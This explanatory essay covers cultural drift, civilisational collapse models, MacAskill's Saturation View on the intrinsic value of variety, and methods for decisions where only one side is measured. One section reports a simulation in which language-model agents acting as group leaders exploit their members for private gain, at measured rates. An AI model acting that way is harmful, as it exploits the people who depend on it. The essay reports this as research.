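A culture may also decline without a tyrant or a sudden disaster. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) that cultures change partly at random, and that competition between them used to remove harmful changes. For most of history there were many separate cultures, and those whose customs made them too poor, weak or small disappeared or copied their neighbours. Hanson thinks cultures are now merging into a few large ones, or even a single world culture. They also face less war, famine and disease, and their values change faster, so harmful values can spread more easily. His main example is low fertility, which could eventually shrink the population and slow innovation.

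Suppose each culture has a 20 per cent chance per century of adopting a harmful value. Among 100 independent cultures, about 80 would avoid it and could outgrow the rest or serve as an example to them. A single culture would face the same 20 per cent chance, but if it adopted the value, there would be no other culture to copy. Hanson thinks competition between companies doesn't solve this problem, because companies in the same culture mostly share its basic values.

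Cultural selection was often extremely cruel, and it favours whatever survives and spreads, whether or not it is good for people. A society that enslaved its neighbours might outcompete a gentler one. People can also correct harmful customs without waiting for their society to fail, by arguing about them or studying the results. Hanson could reply that people judge those results by the values that have drifted.

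Low fertility is weak evidence for his explanation. Birth rates have fallen in countries as different as South Korea, Italy and Iran, and a shared world culture could be the reason, but so could contraception, longer education and lower child mortality, which would affect separate cultures too. The claim that cultures are merging is also uncertain. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had moved further apart, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. People may still be growing more alike in ways the surveys don't cover, such as how many children they want or how long they spend in education.

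### Projections that assume their answer

In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten imagined futures, running each 200 times over 1,000 years. Each year, a civilisation uses some of its resources, and it collapses if they run out or a random disaster strikes. It later restarts with a fraction of its original resources. "Golden Age", a future with distributed rule, never collapsed, while "Big Brother is Watching", a centralised authoritarian future, collapsed almost ten times per run on average. These results may not be a direct comparison of centralised and distributed rule.

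This doesn't show that distributed rule is safer, because the two futures also differ in everything that causes collapse. Golden Age uses none of its resources and faces no disasters, so it can't collapse. Big Brother starts with 400 units of resources, uses 1.2 a year, and has a 0.3 per cent chance of disaster each year. Two other futures with distributed rule used up their resources and collapsed in every run. One of them starts with 900 units and uses 1.3 a year, so its resources should last about 692 years. In the simulation, its first collapse came after 689 years on average.

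Blanco and her co-authors also assume the effects of government. They let civilisations ruled by one person recover 10 to 20 per cent of their resources after a collapse, and those ruled by everyone 20 to 100 per cent. They state that these values don't come from observation. A fair test would give both kinds of government the same resources and dangers, and use recovery rates from real disasters.

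The projections are more useful for studying which factors matter once a civilisation has such limits. In most of the futures that collapsed, the rate of resource use and the fraction recovered afterwards had the largest effects. Blanco and colleagues suggest raising that fraction with stores of knowledge and seeds, such as the vault in Svalbard, which holds over a million seed samples. Seed companies' spare maize lines served the same purpose on a smaller scale after the 1970 blight.

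### AI agents that choose their leaders

In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) let AI agents choose how to govern themselves, to see whether polycentric government (several separate centres of authority) would emerge by itself. Agents can stay independent or join a group under a leader. Group members share a fixed cost of 1 per round, so each pays less in a larger group, but leaders can exploit members for private gain.

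Joining a group lowers a member's payoff by 0.6 per round through lost control, so a group needs at least three members before the saving makes up for this. The leader's incentives set the upper limit on group size. Exploiting a member brings the leader an expected gain of about 1.96 before that member can leave. Losing the member permanently would cost the leader about 2.26 in higher fees in a group of seven, which outweighs the gain, but only about 1.70 in a group of eight, so there the leader benefits from exploitation. With 30 agents, keeping every group between three and seven members requires at least five leaders.

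The researchers ran ten simulations of 20 periods each, using 30 copies of the language model GPT-6 Luna as agents. In five simulations all agents started under one leader, and in the other five they started independently. The researchers called a period polycentric if at least two groups had three to seven members.

| Result | Started under one leader | Started independently |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric periods | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
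| Members exploited after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the gains from joining groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

A share above 100 per cent means that the other members were collectively worse off than if they had stayed independent. Groups kept growing, losing members and re-forming, and some reached 14 members. Exploited members always left at the next opportunity, but leaders could often replace them or win them back, so the threat of departure was weaker than in the theory. This suggests that having somewhere else to go protects people living under rival governments only if their departure does lasting damage to the ruler they leave.

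Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also distinguish between having many leaders and having leaders who behave differently. They gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the same situations that Luna's leaders had faced. Sol started new exploitation in 41.8 per cent of cases and Luna in 31.8 per cent, and their choices matched in 65.7 per cent. Independent choices at those rates would have matched about 53 per cent of the time. The researchers didn't test how closely the choices of copies of the same model match, which matters more for correlated failure.

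The study is very weak evidence about human societies. Luna's agents have no families, armies or homeland, and they can leave a leader without risking their lives. The researchers set the costs and chose the rules for leaving and rejoining. They ran only five matched pairs of simulations. Their definition of a polycentric period depends on group size, not on how leaders treat members. The game has no shared disasters or weapons, and nothing in it can collapse, so it can't show whether several centres of authority would survive longer than one.

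## Is variety worth something apart from its effects?

Variety can help people invent things, and it can help some of them survive a disaster. Neither reason for valuing it would apply in a world with nothing left to invent and no disasters to fear. Some philosophers think such a world would still be better if its people lived in many different ways. If they are right, a comparison that includes every effect on people's welfare, however distant, can still leave out something of value.

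### Two excellent worlds

The philosopher William MacAskill describes two imaginary worlds in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a first draft that grew out of his work with Christian Tarsney. In the first, Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, and almost no two are alike. The best lives are only slightly better than the worst. In the second, Homogeneity, there are just as many people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same body, character and life history.

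MacAskill thinks Variety is better than Homogeneity, the population of copies. But standard population axiologies, the theories that rank whole populations as better or worse, favour Homogeneity. Forethought's summary of *The Saturation View* lists total, average, critical-level and egalitarian views among these theories. They favour Homogeneity because it has more total welfare, more welfare per person, more welfare above any critical level, and perfect equality.

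The result follows from two principles that nearly all these theories accept:

- **Pareto:** if two worlds contain the same people, everyone is at least as well off in the first as in the second, and someone is better off, then the first world is better.
- **Anonymity:** if two worlds contain the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Three people with invented welfare scores are enough to show how the argument works:

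| World | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | Painter, 98 | Doctor, 99 | Musician, 100 |
| Variety\* | Painter, 100 | Doctor, 100 | Musician, 100 |
| Homogeneity | Musician, 100 | Musician, 100 | Musician, 100 |

Variety\* contains the same people leading the same kinds of life as Variety, but the painter and the doctor are now as well off as the musician. By Pareto, Variety\* is better than Variety. Variety\* and Homogeneity both have three people at 100, so by Anonymity they are equally good. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

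Anyone who still prefers Variety has to reject a step in the argument. MacAskill restricts both principles to comparisons in which the kinds of life stay the same. The first step still holds, because the painter remains a painter, but the second fails because it replaces a painter and a doctor with two more musicians.

No society has faced a pure choice between variety and welfare, because attempts to enforce uniformity have tended to make people worse off as well. MacAskill thinks digital minds could change that. A future civilisation might search for the mind that produces the most welfare per unit of resources and then copy it endlessly. If it judges outcomes only by total welfare, its objective is linear, so all the resources go to copies of that mind.

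### How the Saturation View works

In MacAskill's alternative, the value of an experience depends on how many similar experiences exist. An experience's type covers qualities such as awe, warmth, complexity and whether it is visual, but not its level of welfare. A measure of distance places similar types close together in a kind of landscape of all possible types.

An experience adds intensity to its own point in the landscape and to nearby points, in proportion to its welfare. A saturation function, φ, then converts the total intensity at each point into value. The function always rises, but by less and less, and it never exceeds 1. MacAskill calculates good and bad experiences separately. In the default version, the value of a world is

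V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s).

Here I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the intensities of good and bad experience at point s, and C(s) is the most value that point can contribute. The measure μ gives the size of each part of the landscape, so the integrals add up value over all of it. The total of C is finite, so there is a limit to how good or bad a world can be.

In a later post, *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill says that on this view a second copy of a blissful life adds almost as much value as the first. He contrasts this with the theory that two identical experiences are really one. On that theory, an exact copy adds nothing, but a copy with a slightly different background colour has full value, so the best future could consist of countless lives that differ only in trivial details. On the Saturation View, an exact copy and a trivially different one add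 almost the same value.

### Nine kinds of experience

MacAskill illustrates the view with a three-by-three grid of types. The eight outer cells are for experiences with substantial welfare, good or bad, and the central cell is for experiences with welfare close to zero. An outer type spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally, so a corner type reaches four cells and a type in the middle of an edge reaches six. The central type reaches only its own cell.

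The saturation function is φ(x) = x/(x + 1). An intensity of 1 gives a value of 0.5, an intensity of 3 gives 0.75, and the value is always below 1. The value of the world is the sum over all nine cells. The table compares a world that contains only one edge type with a world that divides the same total welfare equally among the eight outer types.

| Total welfare | Value with one edge type | Value with eight types |
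|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 3.43 | 4.10 |
| 80 | 5.58 | 7.99 |
| 800 | 5.96 | 8.89 |

The total value of copies of one type stays below 6 however many there are, because they reach at most six cells, while the value of varied lives can approach 9. When total welfare is low, variety makes almost no difference to value, because the function is almost a straight line near zero. But varied lives with a total welfare of 20 have a value of 6.04, which is more than any number of copies can have.

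The full theory would need a far larger grid. MacAskill suggests at least trillions of trillions of cells, with each experience reaching only a tiny fraction of them. He also prefers a function that stays almost straight until similar experiences become extremely numerous. One example is φ(x) = x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k). With k = 10, it deviates from a straight line by only about one part in 10,000 at half its maximum.

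These choices greatly reduce the importance of variety today. Suppose a type reaches half its maximum value only after 10³⁶ similar lives, roughly the scale MacAskill has in mind. Even with the simpler function, the eight-billionth life of that type would add about two parts in 10²⁶ less value than the first. On this view, a health ministry that made all its hospitals alike would therefore lose almost nothing apart from the effects on people's welfare. The Saturation View could matter enormously for a civilisation that fills galaxies, but it gives very little support for protecting variety in present-day institutions for its own sake.

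### Assumptions chosen for their results

MacAskill also wants to avoid what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If only total welfare matters, any population of wonderful lives is worse than some large enough population of lives barely worth living. In the nine-cell model, barely positive experiences reach only the centre cell, so even 10¹⁰⁰ of them have a value below 1, while a large population with all eight outer types has a value close to 9.

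The model gives this answer because MacAskill put all the barely positive experiences in one cell. The full theory has a similar assumption, low-welfare confinement, which limits how much of the landscape such experiences can light up. MacAskill accepts that the aim of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion can justify this assumption. He also assumes that copies of a single type always leave a substantial part of the landscape dark. The limit on total value can also be justified by its results, because it prevents a tiny chance of a vast reward from outweighing everything else.

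He also offers a more independent defence of low-welfare confinement. Riding a bicycle can be only just pleasant, but creative insight or awe at something sublime perhaps can't, in which case barely positive experiences are less varied. Paolo Lammens, commenting on MacAskill's announcement of *The Saturation View* (2026), objects that barely positive lives might just as plausibly be more varied than excellent ones, and he calls the assumption an ad hoc patch.

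Lives that combine great joys with almost equal suffering also pose a problem because they could cover much of the landscape and still be barely worth living. A comment on *The Saturation View* argues that such lives bring back an even worse form of the Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill accepts that populations of these lives can be better than populations of excellent ones if experiences are the units that count, but says he doesn't find that conclusion repugnant.

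The measure of distance between types raises the same problem. A world of a million musicians who play different instruments is nearly uniform if the measure compares occupations, but varied if it compares what each musician hears. Observing the musicians could not settle which comparison is morally relevant. MacAskill replies that only variety worth having should count, and that identifying it requires careful moral judgement. He leaves open whether some independent idea of similarity could support the structure.

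Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* concludes that MacAskill has fitted his theory to his own intuitions. This isn't a mistake in itself, since philosophers often adjust a theory until it agrees with their considered judgements. But if MacAskill chose an assumption in order to block the Repugnant Conclusion, the theory's success in blocking it is weak evidence that variety has value in itself.

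### Reasons for valuing variety in itself

The idea is much older than the formula. Thomas Aquinas wrote that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels aren't necessarily better than an angel and a stone. MacAskill gives several arguments for a modern version of it.

In the first, he imagines a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything people have yet experienced. Another moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources to produce, so a civilisation repeats that one almost endlessly and the first never happens. He thinks this would be a tremendous loss, even though every experience that occurs is better than the missing one.

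His second argument starts from a single life. Suppose someone could live for an extremely long time and either repeat her best possible experience over and over or have many different wonderful ones. MacAskill thinks most people would choose the varied life, even if they knew the repeated experience would never bore them. If variety matters within a life, he argues, it should also matter somewhat across lives.

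He also points out that being the first of its kind seems to give a thing special value. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. The same may be true of experiences or whole lives.

MacAskill considers two ways to explain these intuitions without giving variety any value of its own. One is that people value variety because it is usually useful. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen's argument that society benefits when some people care intensely about curing cancer and others about homelessness or unjust government. They think society also benefits when people develop unusual moral visions, even though most of these will be wrong. Someone used to such a society might still prefer variety in an imaginary world where it had no use.

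The other explanation is that variety protects against moral error. If people are unsure whether friendship or contemplation is what makes life good, a future with plenty of both will contain some of what matters whichever answer is right. But this reason to value variety would disappear if they knew the answer.

MacAskill accepts that both explanations have some force but says Homogeneity still seems worse to him. That intuition doesn't rule out either explanation, because people can't easily tell where their intuitions come from.

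Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, tries to separate variety's own worth from its usefulness with a more detailed case. A society sends ships to other stars, and each ship founds a colony of about a million people from frozen embryos. Under one plan, every ship carries genetically identical embryos, so the society can build many more ships. Under the other, each ship carries a unique population. There would be fewer colonies, but their people would have a wider range of experiences.

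Unique populations might be more likely to survive unexpected dangers, so Livermore assumes that the larger number of identical colonies more than makes up for this. The colonists might also value their projects less if they knew that near-copies were doing the same things elsewhere, so he assumes that they don't care. He still thinks the greater variety of experience counts in favour of the unique colonies, though he doesn't claim that it must outweigh the additional lives.

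Lammens doubts that such assumptions work. He argues that people can't really imagine repetition without boredom, so boredom affects their judgement even when the example excludes it. They then count the harm of monotony twice, once in the welfare scores and again as a loss of variety. Another commenter isn't persuaded by the argument about firsts. He sees no added value in a polar bear taking a route across the Arctic that no bear has taken before if this makes no difference to anyone's welfare.

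Even people who value variety in itself disagree about what should vary. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Baum and Owe (2022) imagine that a small capsule will be all that remains after the universe is destroyed. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the paper, they would rather fill it with different objects than with identical ones, and they repeat the test with unknown objects that have invented names. Livermore would see no moral difference, because nobody would be left to experience either set.

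Baum and Owe conclude that many types of diversity have value in themselves, but that it may be weak compared with other values. They also discuss the objection that a healthy population becomes more diverse if some of its members fall ill. MacAskill avoids the simplest form of this problem by leaving welfare out of the definition of a type and by subtracting bad experiences. A theory that valued every kind of difference would lack these safeguards.

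The intuition in favour of variety is common enough to take seriously, and it persists in some cases designed to exclude variety's practical benefits. But some thoughtful people who consider the same cases don't share it, and MacAskill says his view will probably not persuade them.

### Who gains from a more varied world?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. A person whose welfare falls from 100 to 98 could complain that her loss makes the world more varied but benefits no one.

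MacAskill replies that anyone who denies that variety has value in itself because it benefits nobody must also deny that nature, art or knowledge has value apart from welfare. Some people deny all of these, so the reply works only against critics who accept at least one. Livermore compares variety to equality, which is also a feature of a whole population rather than of any one person's experience. People can favour equality even in a society whose members don't mind being unequal.

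In his second reply, MacAskill returns to choices within a life. Someone who chooses many different joys will have some moments that are less good than they could have been. One could object on behalf of those moments, but the objection would miss what makes her life as a whole better.

A weakness of this comparison is that one person lives through all the moments of her life and can prefer it to be varied, while nobody lives through all the lives in Variety. MacAskill answers that utilitarians already deny that the boundary between people is morally fundamental, and suggests that, morally speaking, everyone might be living one life. A reader who accepts this has a reason to extend the value of variety across people, but Thornley's objection is just as strong for anyone who thinks each person's loss must be justified to that person.

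A commenter on MacAskill's replies defends variety among people on different grounds. If good relationships are part of welfare, and a relationship with one's own copy is less valuable, each person in a world of identical people would have a worse life. Ordinary theories of welfare could then favour variety without any new formula. But a civilisation could copy an entire community of different people, and the commenter doesn't find a universe full of copies of an improved Earth obviously worse than a more varied one. On this argument, variety would be valuable only up to the size of a good community.

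### How much welfare is variety worth?

The Saturation View can require large sacrifices of welfare. In the nine-cell model, varied lives with a total welfare of 20 are better than copies with a total welfare of a million. The preference for variety can also affect people who already exist. If a region has an intensity of 9, a small benefit there counts a hundredth as much as the same benefit in an empty region, because the slope of x/(x + 1) is 1/(x + 1)².

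Applying the formula to whole lives would mean helping people with unusual lives before people with common ones, even when the latter are worse off and would gain more. Partly for this reason, MacAskill prefers to apply it to experiences. A person with an ordinary life can have rare experiences, and an eccentric can enjoy common ones. This probably reduces the problem without removing it, since people with unusual lives are more likely to have unusual experiences.

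Another reader worried that the view would favour giving extra resources to a few tycoons in a society of equally comfortable people. MacAskill replies that making someone better off doesn't by itself create a new type. If variety stays the same, a more unequal distribution of welfare is never better. But he accepts that an unequal world can be better than an equal one if it is varied enough, much as someone who values art might prefer an unequal world with great art to an equal one without any.

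The value of a life could also depend on beings far away. If enough distant aliens have had experiences like those of a child on Earth, her happiness adds almost nothing to the value of the universe. MacAskill expects this to matter only when enormous numbers of very similar experiences exist. But an infinite universe might contain that many, and then, in the simplest version of his theory, nothing anyone did could make the universe better. He leans towards a more complicated version in which each additional good experience still adds an infinitely small amount of value.

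### When suffering saturates

The most serious problem arises when MacAskill applies the same formula to bad experiences. Suppose an otherwise empty nine-cell world gains one person of a corner type with a welfare of −4. Her suffering adds an intensity of 1 to each of four cells, so the world's value falls by 4 × 0.5 = 2.

Now suppose that people of her type already have a total welfare of −400, which gives each of the four cells an intensity of 100. Adding her raises each intensity to 101, and the world's value falls by only about 0.0004. She suffers as much as before, but her suffering counts about 1/5,000 as much.

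A life with a welfare of 0.001 in the empty central cell adds about 0.001, so creating both lives would improve the world. If the existing suffering came to 40,000, any amount of further suffering of the same type would subtract less than 0.0004 in total, so a single barely positive life could outweigh it.

MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers difficulties with very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view. In a comment on the announcement, Tobias Häberli argues that torture is no less bad for the victim because other people have suffered in the same way. Discounting repeated joy is easier to accept. Although a repeated joy still benefits the person who has it, a civilisation that creates something different instead leaves no existing person in pain.

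One of several ways to handle suffering in the draft is to let good experiences saturate but add up bad ones without limit. Every victim then counts in full, but good can never outweigh more than a fixed amount of bad. In the nine-cell model, three people with a welfare of −4 would outweigh any number of happy lives, because their suffering totals 12 and positive value can't reach 9.

Adding up suffering without limit also brings back extreme gambles. Suppose one option produces a million units of suffering for certain, while another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing 10¹⁹ units and otherwise leads to the best possible world. The second option's expected suffering is ten million units, so someone who maximises expected value would have to choose the certain million units over an almost certain utopia. MacAskill finds such results too implausible to accept.

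Another possibility is to let suffering saturate but allow the worst world to be much further below zero than the best world is above it. A large and varied enough population of sufferers would then be so bad that no amount of happiness could compensate for it. MacAskill isn't sure whether this is a fault. Even with a lower limit, further suffering would eventually add almost nothing to how bad the world is, though it would take more suffering to reach that point.

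MacAskill also asks whether varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering. He imagines one hell where each person suffers a different torture, some slightly less bad than others, and another where everyone is a copy of the worst-off person in the first. He has a weak intuition that the first is worse, although it contains less total suffering. In his replies, he says that people who disagree can treat all bad experiences as a single type, so that variety doesn't make suffering worse. But if each addition to that type still counted for less, a torture could count for less because of other suffering that was nothing like it.

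MacAskill argues that other theories face a similar problem if they limit how bad a world can be and require people to maximise expected value. Suppose someone thinks the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain enormous suffering already. She can choose an act that adds one barely positive life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. If the second universe is close enough to the limit, such a theory implies that she should act. He concludes that a theory must accept choices like this one, accept extreme gambles, or give up maximising expected value.

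He would reduce the problem by keeping the function almost straight up to a limit that affects only worlds with astronomical numbers of near-copies. He thinks people's intuitions about such worlds may be unreliable. Häberli replies that the Repugnant Conclusion also depends on enormous populations, so if intuitions about enormous numbers count against the total view, they should also count against the Saturation View.

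If the limit were low enough for saturation to begin at the scale of a national health service, relieving the pain of a common disease would count for less than relieving equal pain from a rare one. With the limits MacAskill prefers, the difference would be far too small to affect any present decision, so his view gives health services no reason to discount a patient's pain when many others feel the same.

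### Varied lives and cultures that people leave

Livermore thinks the value of diverse experience can help explain why endangered cultures deserve protection. But on his view that value belongs to beings who have experiences, and a culture, which has none of its own, matters for the lives people lead in it. Valuing varied lives therefore does not necessarily give someone a reason to keep every existing culture going.

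A thought experiment by Levy (2002), which Baum and Owe discuss, tests this distinction. A machine painlessly turns members of a disadvantaged minority into members of the dominant culture. They are all willing and may be better off afterwards, but their old culture disappears. Levy, Baum and Owe all recognise an intuition that something bad has happened. Levy argues that the value of diversity can't fully explain this intuition, because a world with many cultures loses only a little diversity when one disappears. People may instead value that particular culture, with its history, language and art.

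Neither value settles what anyone may do to people who want to leave. MacAskill notes that a theory of which outcomes are better doesn't by itself determine how people ought to act. A government could agree that the world would be more varied if a village kept its customs, and still have no right to stop the village's young people from moving to the city. Forcing them to stay would also lower their welfare, and might preserve the outward customs without the experiences that made those customs valuable.

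The value of varied lives also does not favour old kinds of life over new ones. A woman who leaves the village and combines its music with the city's may create a way of living that neither place had before. This could make up for part of what the village loses in the eyes of someone who cares only about variety, but it might not for someone who cares about the village's own culture.

Cosmos Institute emphasizes freedom. It holds that the variety that matters is a by-product of people developing in their own directions, and that variety helps them discover what is worth wanting, as Mill argued. This view supports protecting people's ability to continue a way of life, but not requiring them to continue it.

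MacAskill describes variety as a possible moral public good, something that many people value but none has enough reason to provide alone. Each speaker of a small language, for example, might want it to survive but still move away because the school has closed and the neighbours have gone. Paying for the school would then help the speakers do what they already want. If they would leave even with a good school and neighbours who stayed, the language would survive only if other people learned it or its present speakers gave up the lives they prefer.

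## How can a decision be made when only one side has numbers?

A health ministry that waited to measure every loss would never act, but if it counted only measured effects, it would value every other loss at zero. Several methods avoid both problems. Some need at least a rough estimate of the unmeasured loss. Others need no estimate and instead protect a minimum of variety or limit how far the ministry pursues its metric.

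### How large would the loss have to be?

In a break-even analysis, the analyst calculates how large the unmeasured loss would have to be to cancel the measured gain, then judges whether a loss of that size is plausible.

In the example from the beginning, the uniform plan raises life expectancy from 80 to 81 at once but slows later improvement from 0.20 to 0.18 years per calendar year. Its lead over the varied plan after t years is 1 − 0.02t, so life expectancy is equal under both plans after 50 years. The varied plan then needs another 50 years to make up for the longer lives people had under the uniform plan, because the lead added up over time is t − 0.01t², which returns to zero after 100 years.

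If the ministry doesn't know the slowdown, s, it can find the value that makes the total zero. With a discount rate of r and no limit on how far ahead the ministry looks, the total is 1/r − s/r², which is zero when s equals r. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, for example, the break-even slowdown is 0.03 years per calendar year. The table also covers ministries that stop counting after 30 or 100 years.

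| Discount rate | Break-even slowdown over 30 years | Over 100 years | With no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.067 | 0.020 | Any slowdown |
| 1% | 0.070 | 0.024 | 0.010 |
| 3% | 0.078 | 0.036 | 0.030 |
| 5% | 0.088 | 0.052 | 0.050 |

A ministry that looks only 30 years ahead should accept the plan unless it would wipe out at least a third of all improvement. With no discounting and no time limit, even the smallest permanent slowdown eventually outweighs the gain. The choice of horizon and discount rate is therefore a value judgement. Once the ministry has made it, it can replace a general worry about diversity with an estimate of whether uniformity could slow progress enough to outweigh the gain. Over 100 years without discounting, the threshold is a slowdown of 0.02 years per calendar year.

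An upper limit on the unmeasured loss may be enough to decide. Suppose that at most 0.04 of the yearly gain of 0.20 comes from improvements that the country's own hospitals discover, and the rest comes from sources such as safer roads, less smoking and foreign medicines. The plan would then have to suppress at least half of the hospitals' discoveries to reach the break-even loss of 0.02 a year. If the hospitals contributed only 0.01, even suppressing all their discoveries would not reach it.

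The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 headed the White House office that reviews federal regulations, recommends looking for upper or lower limits of this kind (*The Limits of Quantification*, 2014). If no limits are available, he suggests comparing the loss with something that already has a value. For the uniform plan, one comparison is the European slowdown after 2011, which was four times as large as the break-even figure of 0.02. If comparisons fail too, he recommends "conditional justification", in which officials state what information is missing and under what conditions the policy would be worthwhile.

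### Break-even analysis in practice

American regulators have used the method for benefits such as dignity. In *Balancing Unquantified Harms and Benefits in Antitrust Cases* (2019), the judge Douglas Ginsburg describes a rule that required more space in public toilets for people in wheelchairs. Its costs exceeded its quantified benefits by less than five cents per visit. The Department of Justice judged that users would value independence and freedom from humiliation at more than that. In another case, the department valued the prevention of a sexual assault in prison at $310,000 to $480,000. At that value, the benefits of new safeguards would match their costs if they prevented 1,671 assaults, less than 1 per cent of the annual number.

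A 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars was a closer case. Sunstein reports that its projected costs were $546 million to $620 million and its quantified benefits were $265 million to $396 million. Officials argued that the usual dollar value of a life left out the anguish of parents who run over their own children. According to Ginsburg, an earlier analysis had found that the rule would be justified if preventing such accidents was worth $65 to $79 per vehicle.

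These benefits are easier to judge than lost innovation because the people who receive them exist and officials can ask what the benefits mean to them.

Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad*, doubts that officials who can't estimate a risk can set reliable limits on it. He points to groupthink, optimism and a tendency to neglect distant losses. He also questions the values used for comparison. Those for prison assaults imply that someone would accept a one-in-a-hundred yearly risk of such an assault for about $4,000 in extra pay, and he sees no particular reason to trust that.

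Farber's warning about unlikely but severe losses applies to the uniform plan. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the plan slows improvement by 0.01 years per calendar year and a 10 per cent chance that it slows it by 0.15. The slowdown will probably be below the 100-year break-even point of 0.02, but the expected slowdown is 0.024, so on average the plan does more harm than good. An analyst who asked only whether the slowdown would probably exceed the break-even point would wrongly favour the plan. Farber concludes only that supporters of break-even analysis haven't shown it to be better than the alternatives, not that it is useless.

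### Putting a price on diversity

A ministry with a budget for protecting variety has to decide what to protect first. The economist Martin Weitzman studied the same problem for endangered species. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, derived a ranking formula from a model of how to preserve the most diversity on a limited budget. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, list its four ingredients, which combine as

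R = (D + U) × ΔP/C.

D is a species' distinctiveness, U is the direct value people place on it, ΔP is how much protection increases its chance of survival, and C is the cost of that protection. The species with the highest R comes first. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) suggests measuring distinctiveness by how long ago a species last shared an ancestor with another species.

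Keeping D and U apart matters because people often defend a species in the name of diversity when their reason is something else. In *What to Preserve*, Weitzman gives the example of the whooping crane, whose beauty is a reason to save it but is unrelated to how much it differs from other cranes.

Applied to three surgical techniques that might die out, with invented figures, the formula gives this ranking:

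| Technique | D | U | ΔP | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and unusual | 8 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.50 |
| Popular, with close relatives | 1 | 8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Most unusual of all | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.28 |

The most distinctive technique ranks last because protecting it costs a lot and achieves little. A campaign to save whatever was most unusual would waste much of its money.

The formula requires distinctiveness (D) and direct value (U) in the same units, but there is no common unit when only one side has numbers. If a unit of distinctiveness is worth less than about 45 per cent of a unit of direct value, the popular technique moves into first place. The method is therefore most useful for dividing a budget already set aside for diversity, but it can't determine how large that budget should be.

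The ranking also goes wrong if the ministry treats interdependent items separately. A technique may survive only while another school trains its teachers. Courtois and colleagues extend Weitzman's method to species that affect each other's survival. Near-copies cause a similar problem. Each has a low D as long as the other exists, so a ministry that never recalculated D might let both disappear.

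Sometimes a price for lost diversity can be based on a measurable danger. In *Economic Profitability versus Ecological Entropy*, Weitzman models farmers who choose between the most profitable crop and others. Planting more of the most profitable crop makes a new disease more likely to evolve and attack it everywhere, but each farmer bears only a little of that risk. A tax on that crop could correct this, much as a tax on pollution would. In his model, the entropy measure behind one of the standard diversity indices also measures how well the whole system resists failure. This is a reason to use that index, at least for crops and diseases that behave as he assumes.

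### Setting a floor

When nobody can agree on a price for variety, a government can set a minimum level of it to protect. The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed such a safe minimum standard for natural resources in 1952. Richard Bishop restated it in 1978 as a rule to preserve a species unless the social cost is unacceptably large.

Suppose a ministry requires that at least 10 per cent of its 100,000 stroke patients a year receive alternatives to the leading treatment. If the leading treatment provides 10 QALYs per patient and the alternatives provide 9.9, patients lose 1,000 QALYs a year under this floor. If the alternatives provide only 9, they lose 10,000. A ministry that would keep the floor in the first case but abandon it in the second still has a limit on how much health it will give up for diversity, somewhere between those two figures. A floor helps because the ministry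 needs to think about that limit only when the loss becomes large.

Supporters sometimes justify the standard by saying that society should avoid the worst possible result. Richard Ready and Bishop showed in 1991 that this argument can support either preservation or extinction. Suppose an epidemic would cause a loss of 100 and preserving a rare plant costs 1. If the plant is a known cure but the epidemic may never come, the worst loss is 1 if society preserves the plant and 100 if it doesn't, so society should preserve it. But if the epidemic is already here and the plant may not be a cure, the worst loss is 101 with preservation and 100 without it. Under the same rule, society should then let the plant die out, even if it has an excellent chance of being the cure.

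The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 comes close to setting a floor. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped work on the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a small fish. Congress then set up a committee that could grant exemptions. The committee refused to exempt the dam, so Congress exempted it. In 2025 biologists who had re-examined the fish concluded that it wasn't a separate species. Politicians can override a floor when they think it sacrifices too much, and what it protects depends on what counts as a kind worth keeping.

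### Plans that work under many assumptions

In robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, analysts test each plan under many combinations of assumptions, so they don't need a single best estimate. They look for the conditions in which each plan fails and use what they find to design better plans.

A ministry might add a third option, a mixed plan that requires best practice in 80 per cent of hospitals and leaves the others free, so the immediate gain is 0.8 years. Suppose the free hospitals still make most of the discoveries, which everyone can copy, so the plan causes only a quarter of the slowdown. The table shows each plan's yearly lead over the varied plan, summed over 100 years without discounting.

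| Slowdown under full uniformity | Uniform plan | Varied plan | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| 0.05 | −150 | 0 | 17.5 |

The mixed plan is at most 20 below the best available plan, while the varied plan can be 100 below it and the uniform plan 167.5. A ministry with no idea which row is correct has a good reason to choose the mixed plan.

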